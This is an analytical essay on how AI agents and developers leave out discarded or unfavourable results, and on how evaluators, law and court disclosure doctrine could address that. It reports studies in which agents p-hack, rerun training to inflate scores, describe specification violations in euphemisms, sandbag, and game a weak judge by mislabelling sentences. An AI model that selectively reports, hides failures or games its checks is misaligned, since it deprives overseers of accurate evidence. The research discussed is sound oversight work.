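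An agent's description of its own motives is no more reliable. In a third example, Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare policies, and tested six outcomes. It wrote in its log that testing the others was only a "breadth check" and that the results were not driving its decisions. It then led with the outcome that had "the clearest negative estimate". On replay, it was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was at least as favourable as the original.

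Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the minimum-wage data. It refused to lead with its most striking result, saying that it had looked at about 30 results and that reporting the smallest p-value would exaggerate the evidence. Its multiplier was almost exactly 1. It recognised the famous study in about 19% of its logs, but it also showed no significant selection when the researchers disguised the data. Yet the same model reported significant effects in 74% of the trials where there were none, so an overseer can't assume that an agent that shows restraint on one task will show it on the next.

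### A new verdict from the same estimates

An agent can also mislead without hiding any estimates, by changing how it draws a conclusion from them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied this by having Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 teams of human researchers had already investigated. They ran each agent 20 times on the same data, then repeated the runs with an added instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

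Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under the neutral prompt and in 18 with the added instruction. Its estimates barely changed. The average share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error. Codex reached that conclusion in 3 runs under the neutral prompt and 5 with the added instruction, a difference that could easily be chance.

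Alizadeh and colleagues traced most of Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six coefficients had to be negative and significant. With the added instruction, 8 did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule set beforehand fell further, from 10 to 2. Of the 12 plans written with the added instruction that set no criterion, at least 10 led to a verdict of support. Claude Code visibly loosened its standard in only three runs, and in the others readers generally had no standard to compare the verdict with.

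A milder prompt had little effect. When the researchers told the agents to act as a social scientist who believed in the hypothesis, without asking them to pick results, Claude Code's supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4. Both increases could be due to chance.

Claude Code was following the user's instruction, so that user would hardly be deceived. Someone who later reads the conclusion without seeing the prompt, such as an official, could be misled. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run even under the neutral prompt, so giving that person every regression would help only if they had time to work through them. The prompt and the original plan would be much quicker to read and would reveal more.

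### Reruns that the write-up left out

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which reports a test that gave agents both a hard task and a motive to make their results look good. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to each of two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Neither came close to the human-made method that Epoch used for comparison.

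When they failed to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs. Training is partly random, so picking the best of these runs raises the score by chance. Transcripts show that both agents had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own.

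Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or built on existing work. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. Either way, an overseer would have to check each claim, as the Epoch researchers did. They could discount the inflated scores because they had the transcripts.

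GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher on the same task, but by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It didn't mention that method by name, even though it had searched the supplied code for the name while it worked. A full list of failed runs would not have revealed this omission, because it concerned where the idea came from.

Programming agents show a similar gap between reasoning and report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined episodes in which an agent cheated by writing code that broke its specification. Two language models read each agent's reasoning and its report to the user, and the researchers counted a feature only when both models found it. Nearly every cheating agent had recognised the conflict, but how openly they told the user varied widely from model to model. Many admitted something but in neutral language,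 calling the offending code a "calibration expectation" or a "compatibility value". A user would have to know the specification well to realise that such a phrase describes a violation. These agents could not alter their logs, so the record of their reasoning survived, but an agent with wider access to its own machine might be able to change that record.

### Training models to confess

If agents often recognise what they leave out, a developer could try to train them to disclose it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such method. After the model answers a request, the developer asks for a second output, called a confession. The model uses it to list the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assess whether the answer met each one, and note any doubts or difficult judgement calls.

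This differs from simply asking because of the scoring. During training, one score rewards the main answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and a separate score rewards the confession only for honesty. If a model cheats on a test and then admits it, the model keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The wording suggests that this is a share of all answers. If so, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it failed to confess in 22% of those cases. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that the training was small-scale. GPT-5 Thinking is also several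 generations old.

A second experiment tested whether the model would also learn to fool the judge that scored its confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was a weak model that counted badly. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge often accepted this. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

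Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by arguing that the truth is easier to tell than an elaborate lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. Lying again in the confession might also work half the time, but the model could instead point to the exact line where it cheated, which the judge can easily verify. Honesty earns more reward in the confession as long as an honest admission convinces the judge more than half the time.

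The argument is persuasive for cheating that the judge has a fair chance of noticing. It is weaker when the model falsely says it has nothing to report, because the judge has to check that by examining the whole answer again, which it was already bad at. A more capable model may also get better at predicting which denials the judge will believe.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name the goal it had failed and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training it appeared to confess less often on this test, mostly because it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak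 and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but a safety team would care more about the reason than about the wrong answers.

Reading the model's written reasoning often worked better than reading its confession, although the confession helped on some tests. Barak and colleagues expect the two to complement each other. Confessions might remain useful if training made written reasoning harder to follow, and in OpenAI's tests they worked even when the model answered without written reasoning. But a confession has a fixed structure, and even an honest model may not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

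An abandoned attempt could easily be such a problem. OpenAI's evaluations covered problems such as cheating, made-up facts and broken instructions, and an agent can leave out a failed attempt without doing any of these. If a programmer asks only for a working payroll patch, an agent that tries six patches and submits a seventh has followed its instructions and has nothing to confess. The programmer could also tell the agent to list every patch it dropped and why. The agent would then have to assess in its confession whether that list was complete.

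Even an honest confession from an agent would cover only its own run. When the software starts eight runs, the agent that writes the winning patch has no information about the other seven, so the number of runs has to come from the software.

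## What do AI developers show outside overseers, and what do they withhold?

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to show some of their discarded material to a few outside evaluators. The public sees far less. In one important case, it got the evaluators' conclusion without most of the supporting evidence.

Much of the experience with outside oversight so far comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to models and let it use them for free.

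### Reading the private version

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public would not. In March 2026, METR again received the unredacted text when it reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and its review summarised both the redactions and Anthropic's argument (METR, 2026).

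Someone who has only a summary can't tell whether it matches the data. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey on the use of the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticised the survey for its small sample, in which a single answer counts for more. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

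In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. It also states that there were no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But Anthropic's risk report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A developer can therefore withhold a great deal without redacting anything, and an overseer who asks only about redactions will miss evidence that was never in the draft.

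METR has also tried reviewing companies instead of individual models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model releases, so a model that is never released could still be reviewed.

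Redactions mattered less in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, where the evaluators saw less. Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. None of this affected METR's conclusions. Evaluators who test a finished model can publish most of what they find, while those who read a company's training records may reach a better conclusion but will base it on evidence that the company has strong reasons to keep secret.

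### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for the team's six members. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

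Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses and how it trains its models. Evaluators are meant to make up for this by examining the evidence in private and publishing their conclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised this access in September and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts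 some of those employees. The law would generally treat accountants as having a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit, and Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably fail a similar standard.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate, but friendships and shared offices are harder to rule out in a small field. Such ties are weak evidence of bias in any particular report, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence more than once. The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can legally demand documents, even if the bank dislikes its findings, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. This gives METR a good view of what Anthropic is willing to show, which is valuable, but METR can't compel Anthropic to show anything else.

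### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much AI had contributed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could use benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and could talk to researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

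Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised the team.

Some of the evidence is public. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, this score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

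A reader with only the benchmark analysis would have trouble ruling out a very small speed-up. METR's firmer view also rested on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster.

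METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The table resembles the description that US federal courts require from a party that withholds a privileged document. In court, the opposing party can challenge the claim of privilege before a judge, but a reader of METR's assessment has nobody to appeal to about a redaction.

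Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on scaling up models safely, defended the redactions. According to Brinsa, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

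Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the worry is that AI development is speeding up, publishing methods for speeding it up would make matters worse. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its competitors, and Chan and Huamani note that it was about to sell shares to the public. An outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another team might have interpreted the same records differently, but the redactions prevent any other team from trying.

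METR's judgement about the cause of the speed-up depends even more on trust. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, but called that figure subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight because a researcher who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for the same training run.

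The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

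In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it made a close and uncertain call look clear. It left out how near the company was to the threshold and how sure it was of that estimate, which an overseer needs to know when a company is near a threshold.

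### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announces agreements with four organisations for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory taking part, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

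The assessors will still see a lot of discarded material. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for several of the assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected unreleased models, checkpoints saved during training, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour |
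| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) | Samples of checkpoints, training attempts, test attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | At least one internal-only model and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The internal workings of models |

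METR's part of the pilot comes closest to the report's fourth answer, which is to show overseers a random sample of the discarded material, although "sampling" in the pilot may not mean random selection. OpenAI chose the run, but within it METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

The companies and assessors have agreed detailed limits on publication. OpenAI can ask all four assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month project by a team of six and emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally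 confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Under that last rule, an employee's casual remark that a model failed a test gives Apollo a lead, but Apollo can't use it as evidence until OpenAI or another source confirms it. This protects OpenAI against misunderstandings and gossip. It also lets the company block an accurate statement, though Apollo would then report that the company had declined to confirm something.

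Transluce begins six weeks of work in early December. It can ask for further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff Transluce sends. If the two organizations disagree about redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

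Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well improve the models, but it gives outsiders less to check.

### Failed tests of a model nobody can use

Transluce's terms allow it to study an internal-only model but not to publish any results about one. If a developer decides not to release a model because it misbehaves, the public would learn nothing about that misbehaviour from an assessment under these terms.

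GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, is an obvious example of a discarded candidate, although nothing public indicates that Transluce will study it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) attributes the decision to more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Should the company also have to disclose the failed tests of GPT-6.1 Astra?

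One argument against disclosure is that no customer can use the model, so its failures can't hurt the public in the way a released model's could. The test records might also reveal how OpenAI trains its models or how to get past its safeguards. And a company that spends heavily on a model and then decides not to sell it has done what most overseers would want. Making it publish an embarrassing account of that decision could discourage other companies from testing as hard.

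But a model can do damage before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and that a misaligned one (a model whose aims differ from its developer's) might try to corrupt its successor. It argues that testing only the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Overseers who know only that a developer decided not to sell a model can't tell whether employees still use it or whether its output was used to train another.

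The failed tests would also help an overseer judge the final model. Suppose a developer keeps training new versions until one passes a safety test. As with the password test, the pass means less if many versions failed first. But it would be unfair to treat every earlier failure as another try with the same odds of passing, because the developer may have found the fault and fixed it. An overseer would want to know what went wrong, what the developer changed, and whether the new version passed only the old tests or fresh ones as well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour. Comparing the versions before and after a fix wouldn't settle that, but it would give an overseer more evidence than the final pass alone.

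Anthropic has shown that a company can discuss an unreleased model in public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A reasonable rule for a shelved model would be for the developer to give evaluators the full test records and briefly tell the public which kinds of test the model failed, whether anyone still uses it and what changed in its successor. The developer could do this without publishing its training method.

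### What the law asks for

American state laws mostly require summaries, and they require the fullest public disclosures when a model is released. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. When they release such a model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. They can do this without publishing individual test runs or saying how many there were.

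A shelved model doesn't trigger that report. The law separately requires large developers to periodically send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office can therefore learn of risks that the public can't see.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. This exception makes some sense, because a good test should sometimes catch a model deceiving, and immediate reports of every case would send the state too many routine results. But it also means that deception found in such a test doesn't count as an incident, even though it may be the most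 informative negative result a developer has.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This clause does not require the developer to keep test results that were never in the document.

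The same law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may be the most useful provision for discarded results. A developer who ran a test 27 times and announced only the single pass would be telling the truth about that run, but could still mislead people about the model. Whether the omission broke the law would depend partly on whether it was material, which courts have long judged in other fields.

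New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep records of their safety tests and results while a model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law and appear to have removed that requirement. This is a loss for anyone interested in negative results, because an investigator would ask for those records first. The act does require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, as The Paypers notes in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

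*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Requiring audits by law partly answers Gyges's complaint that a company can withdraw an evaluator's authority. How much auditors learn about discarded tests will depend on which records they can demand and whether the company has kept them.

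The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to show their underlying results. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to send a model report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, by the time they put the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report must include all model evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests.

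The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any particular outputs that matter to understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for more random samples. This combination is well designed because five samples are too few to find rare misbehaviour. If 1% of the outputs in a test are harmful, there is only about a 5% chance that five random samples will include one. A regulator can use the random samples to check whether the developer has described ordinary results fairly. To find rare failures, the regulator must rely on the developer to select the relevant outputs or request a much larger sample.

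The public gets less than the regulator, because signatories to the voluntary code publish only a summary of the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Act, which is binding, allows fines for giving the regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The word "incomplete" could matter for discarded results, because a developer can answer a question accurately and still leave out the runs that went badly.

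### Why publish a negative result?

Cotra argues that companies should publish their failures even if regulators and evaluators can see them, because the science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is too young for private review to suffice. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for testing such claims. If the evidence stays private, outsiders have to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement, and researchers can't work out what a good standard would be.

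The argument applies especially to failures, because selection can happen across a whole field as well as inside one company. Suppose ten laboratories each try a safety technique that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of getting an encouraging result by luck. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. If only that laboratory publishes, everyone else reads about a promising method but not about the nine failures. An evaluator inside one company would be unlikely to notice, because no laboratory has hidden anything from its own evaluators.

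But publishing a failure in full can do harm. A detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help an attacker, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then pass the test without being any safer. What the developer tried, how many times, and whether it worked are much of what makes a report valuable, and disclosing them carries little of this danger. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, that it would help others build more capable models faster, is much weaker for a safety method that failed, because competitors who learn of the failure would mostly save the money they might have spent repeating it.

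## What does the law count as material evidence?

Developers have good reasons not to publish every result, so someone must decide which of the discarded ones matter. Courts face the same problem with evidence and use a test called materiality, which is whether evidence matters enough that a party must disclose it or that withholding it has consequences. American courts developed the best-known version in criminal cases, where the prosecution usually knows far more about the investigation than the accused does.

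### One dangerous run in twelve

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into a simulated company network. Each run gets a score from 0 to 100, and the developer treats 50 or more as dangerous. Of twelve runs, eleven score 30 and one scores 66. The developer tells a regulator that the average score was 33 and doesn't mention the individual scores.

The average is correct, but the regulator would probably want to know about the 66. If the model crosses the threshold on one run in twelve, an attacker who runs it ten times has a 58% chance of getting at least one dangerous result. Twelve runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and it could plausibly be below 1% or above a third. The high score might also come from a fault in the scoring software, so it is a warning rather than proof that the model is dangerous.

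In a comparison with a criminal case, the developer is like the prosecutor because it holds the evidence and wants a particular decision. The regulator is like both the defence, because it needs the missing evidence, and the court, because it makes the decision.

### A reasonable probability of a different result

Maryland tried John Brady and his companion Charles Boblit separately for a murder during a robbery. Brady admitted taking part but said that Boblit had killed the man. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements to the police. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. In *Brady v. Maryland* (Douglas, 1963), the US Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence after the defence has asked for it violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, whether or not the prosecution acted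 in good faith. Boblit's confession could have affected only Brady's sentence, so Brady got a new trial on punishment alone.

The Brady rule, a US constitutional rule, requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. The US Supreme Court later extended it to cases in which the defence had made no request. The modern definition of "material" dates from the Court's decision in *United States v. Bagley* (1985).

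Hughes Bagley, who faced drug and firearms charges, asked for details of any "deals, promises or inducements" offered to witnesses. The government gave him sworn statements from its two main witnesses that nobody had promised them a reward. After he was convicted on the drug charges, Bagley used freedom of information law to obtain contracts both men had signed to be paid by the government for information. The government had paid each man $300 after the trial.

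The Court held that the Brady rule covers evidence that damages a witness's credibility as well as evidence that points to innocence. Either kind is material only if there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosing it would have changed the result, meaning a probability high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to apply this test to the contracts.

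Whether the score of 66 is material depends on how the regulator makes its decision. If the regulator approves any model that averages below 50, the score is immaterial because it would not change the decision. The score is plainly material if a single run at 50 or more is enough to block release. Most regulators would use some judgement, so a court would have to estimate what a reasonable regulator would have done with the full results.

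In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court made that estimate easier for the side that didn't get the evidence. A Louisiana jury had sentenced Curtis Kyles to death for shooting a woman in a supermarket car park. Before the trial, the prosecution told his lawyer that it had "no exculpatory evidence of any nature". But the police had statements from six eyewitnesses whose descriptions of the killer differed widely. They also had several inconsistent statements from an informant known as Beanie, who had been driving the victim's car and was keen to see Kyles arrested.

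The police had also listed the cars still parked around the supermarket that evening, because they thought the killer might have left his own car behind. Kyles's car was not on the list. The prosecution withheld this negative result while arguing to the jury that the killer had left his car there and that a grainy photograph showed Kyles's car.

The Court voted five to four to order a new trial. It said that a reasonable probability can be less than an even chance, so Kyles didn't have to show that the jury would probably have acquitted him. It also held that courts must weigh all the withheld evidence together. The majority thought the car list mattered less than the witness statements, but weighed it along with them.

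Weighing evidence together can change the answer completely. Suppose the regulator puts the odds that the model is dangerous at 1 to 20, or about 5%. The developer has withheld four unrelated items, each of which would double those odds:

- the run that scored 66;
- a note that several low-scoring runs had stopped early;
- a similar high score from the previous version of the model;
- a tester's complaint that the simulated network was harder to enter than a real one.

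Any one of these alone would raise the chance of danger to 9%, which might not affect the decision. All four together would raise it to 44%. A developer who considered each one separately could conclude that none of them needed to be disclosed.

*Kyles* also made prosecutors responsible for favourable evidence that the police know about and don't pass on. In the same way, a developer's chief executive would still be responsible for the 66 even if the testing team had reported only the average.

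In *Strickler v. Greene* (1999), the Supreme Court set out the three elements of a Brady violation. The evidence must favour the accused, the state must have suppressed it, deliberately or by accident, and the accused must have suffered prejudice, which here means that the evidence was material. Tommy Strickler proved only the first two. At his murder trial in Virginia, a witness had described the victim's abduction in vivid detail, but undisclosed police notes and letters showed that she had remembered much less at first. The Court found the other evidence so strong that the jury would probably have reached the same verdict, and it let the death sentence stand. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three elements as the starting point for its study of prosecutors' search software.

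The score of 66 clearly meets the first two elements, since it counts against the developer's claim and the developer left it out. The argument would be about the third element, as it was in Strickler's case.

### Judging one's own case in advance

An appeal judge applies these tests with the whole trial on record, but a prosecutor has to apply them beforehand, while trying to win the case and without knowing what the defence will argue or which witnesses the jury will believe. Justice Thurgood Marshall raised this objection in his *Bagley* dissent, writing that the standard invites a prosecutor with conflicting interests "to gamble, to play the odds". A prosecutor who withholds evidence often has a good chance of avoiding an appeal over it, because the defence can't appeal over evidence it doesn't know about.

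Honest prosecutors also fail to disclose material evidence. Hartline and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't understand the defence's theory may not recognise the evidence that supports it. They cite Jennifer Mason McAward's study of 386 court rulings from 2004 to 2022, which found that 42% of Brady violations were unintentional. The study could include only disputes that reached a court, so it can't show how much withheld evidence is never discovered.

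The developer is in much the same position. Its engineers may sincerely believe that the 66 came from a faulty run, and the company will lose money if the regulator delays the release. The engineers also can't know what else the regulator has learned. If another company had reported a similar result from a similar model the week before, a score that looked like noise to one developer would be part of a pattern.

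The majority in *Bagley* argued against a broader rule. It said that if every failure to disclose favourable evidence counted as an error, however minor the evidence, prosecutors would face "an impossible burden" and no verdict would be safe. That is a good reason not to overturn a conviction over a trivial omission, but a much weaker reason to let a prosecutor withhold evidence before the trial, when there is no verdict to protect. Marshall wanted prosecutors to disclose everything that reasonably appeared favourable, and courts to ask only afterwards whether an omission had done any harm.

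In *Kyles*, the U.S. Supreme Court expected careful prosecutors to disclose favourable evidence when they were unsure whether it was material, and many no doubt do. But this caution depends on the prosecutor's fear that the evidence will come out anyway, and a developer has little reason to fear that when it alone holds the scores of its test runs.

### Rules that don't depend on the verdict

Several other rules don require the discloser to predict the result. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.8(d), which most states have adopted in some form, requires prosecutors to disclose in good time all evidence they know of that tends to negate guilt or reduce the seriousness of the offence. The association's ethics committee said in 2009 that this duty applies whether or not the evidence is material. State courts disagree about whether it does, and some interpret their own version as requiring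 no more than the Brady rule. A prosecutor who breaks the rule risks professional discipline, but the breach doesn't by itself entitle the accused to a new trial.

Under the ethics committee's interpretation, the developer would have to report the score of 66 without being asked, because it tends to negate the claim that the model is safe. This would be true whether or not the score would have changed the regulator's mind.

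The civil courts use a broader test. Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. (Work product, meaning material prepared for litigation by a party or its lawyers, has its own protection.) The evidence doesn't have to favour either side. To judge proportionality, the court considers six things:

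- the importance of the issues;
- the amount of money in dispute;
- each side's access to the information;
- each side's resources;
- how much the material would help to resolve the issues;
- whether the burden or expense would outweigh the likely benefit.

Under this test, the regulator would get every score from the twelve runs. The issue is important, only the developer has the information, and a list of twelve numbers takes almost no effort to produce. The full run logs would take more effort to prepare and read, but for twelve runs a judge would probably order them too. For 100,000 runs, the developer could reasonably object. But the regulator would normally have to know what to ask for, as with the programmer's unseen patches.

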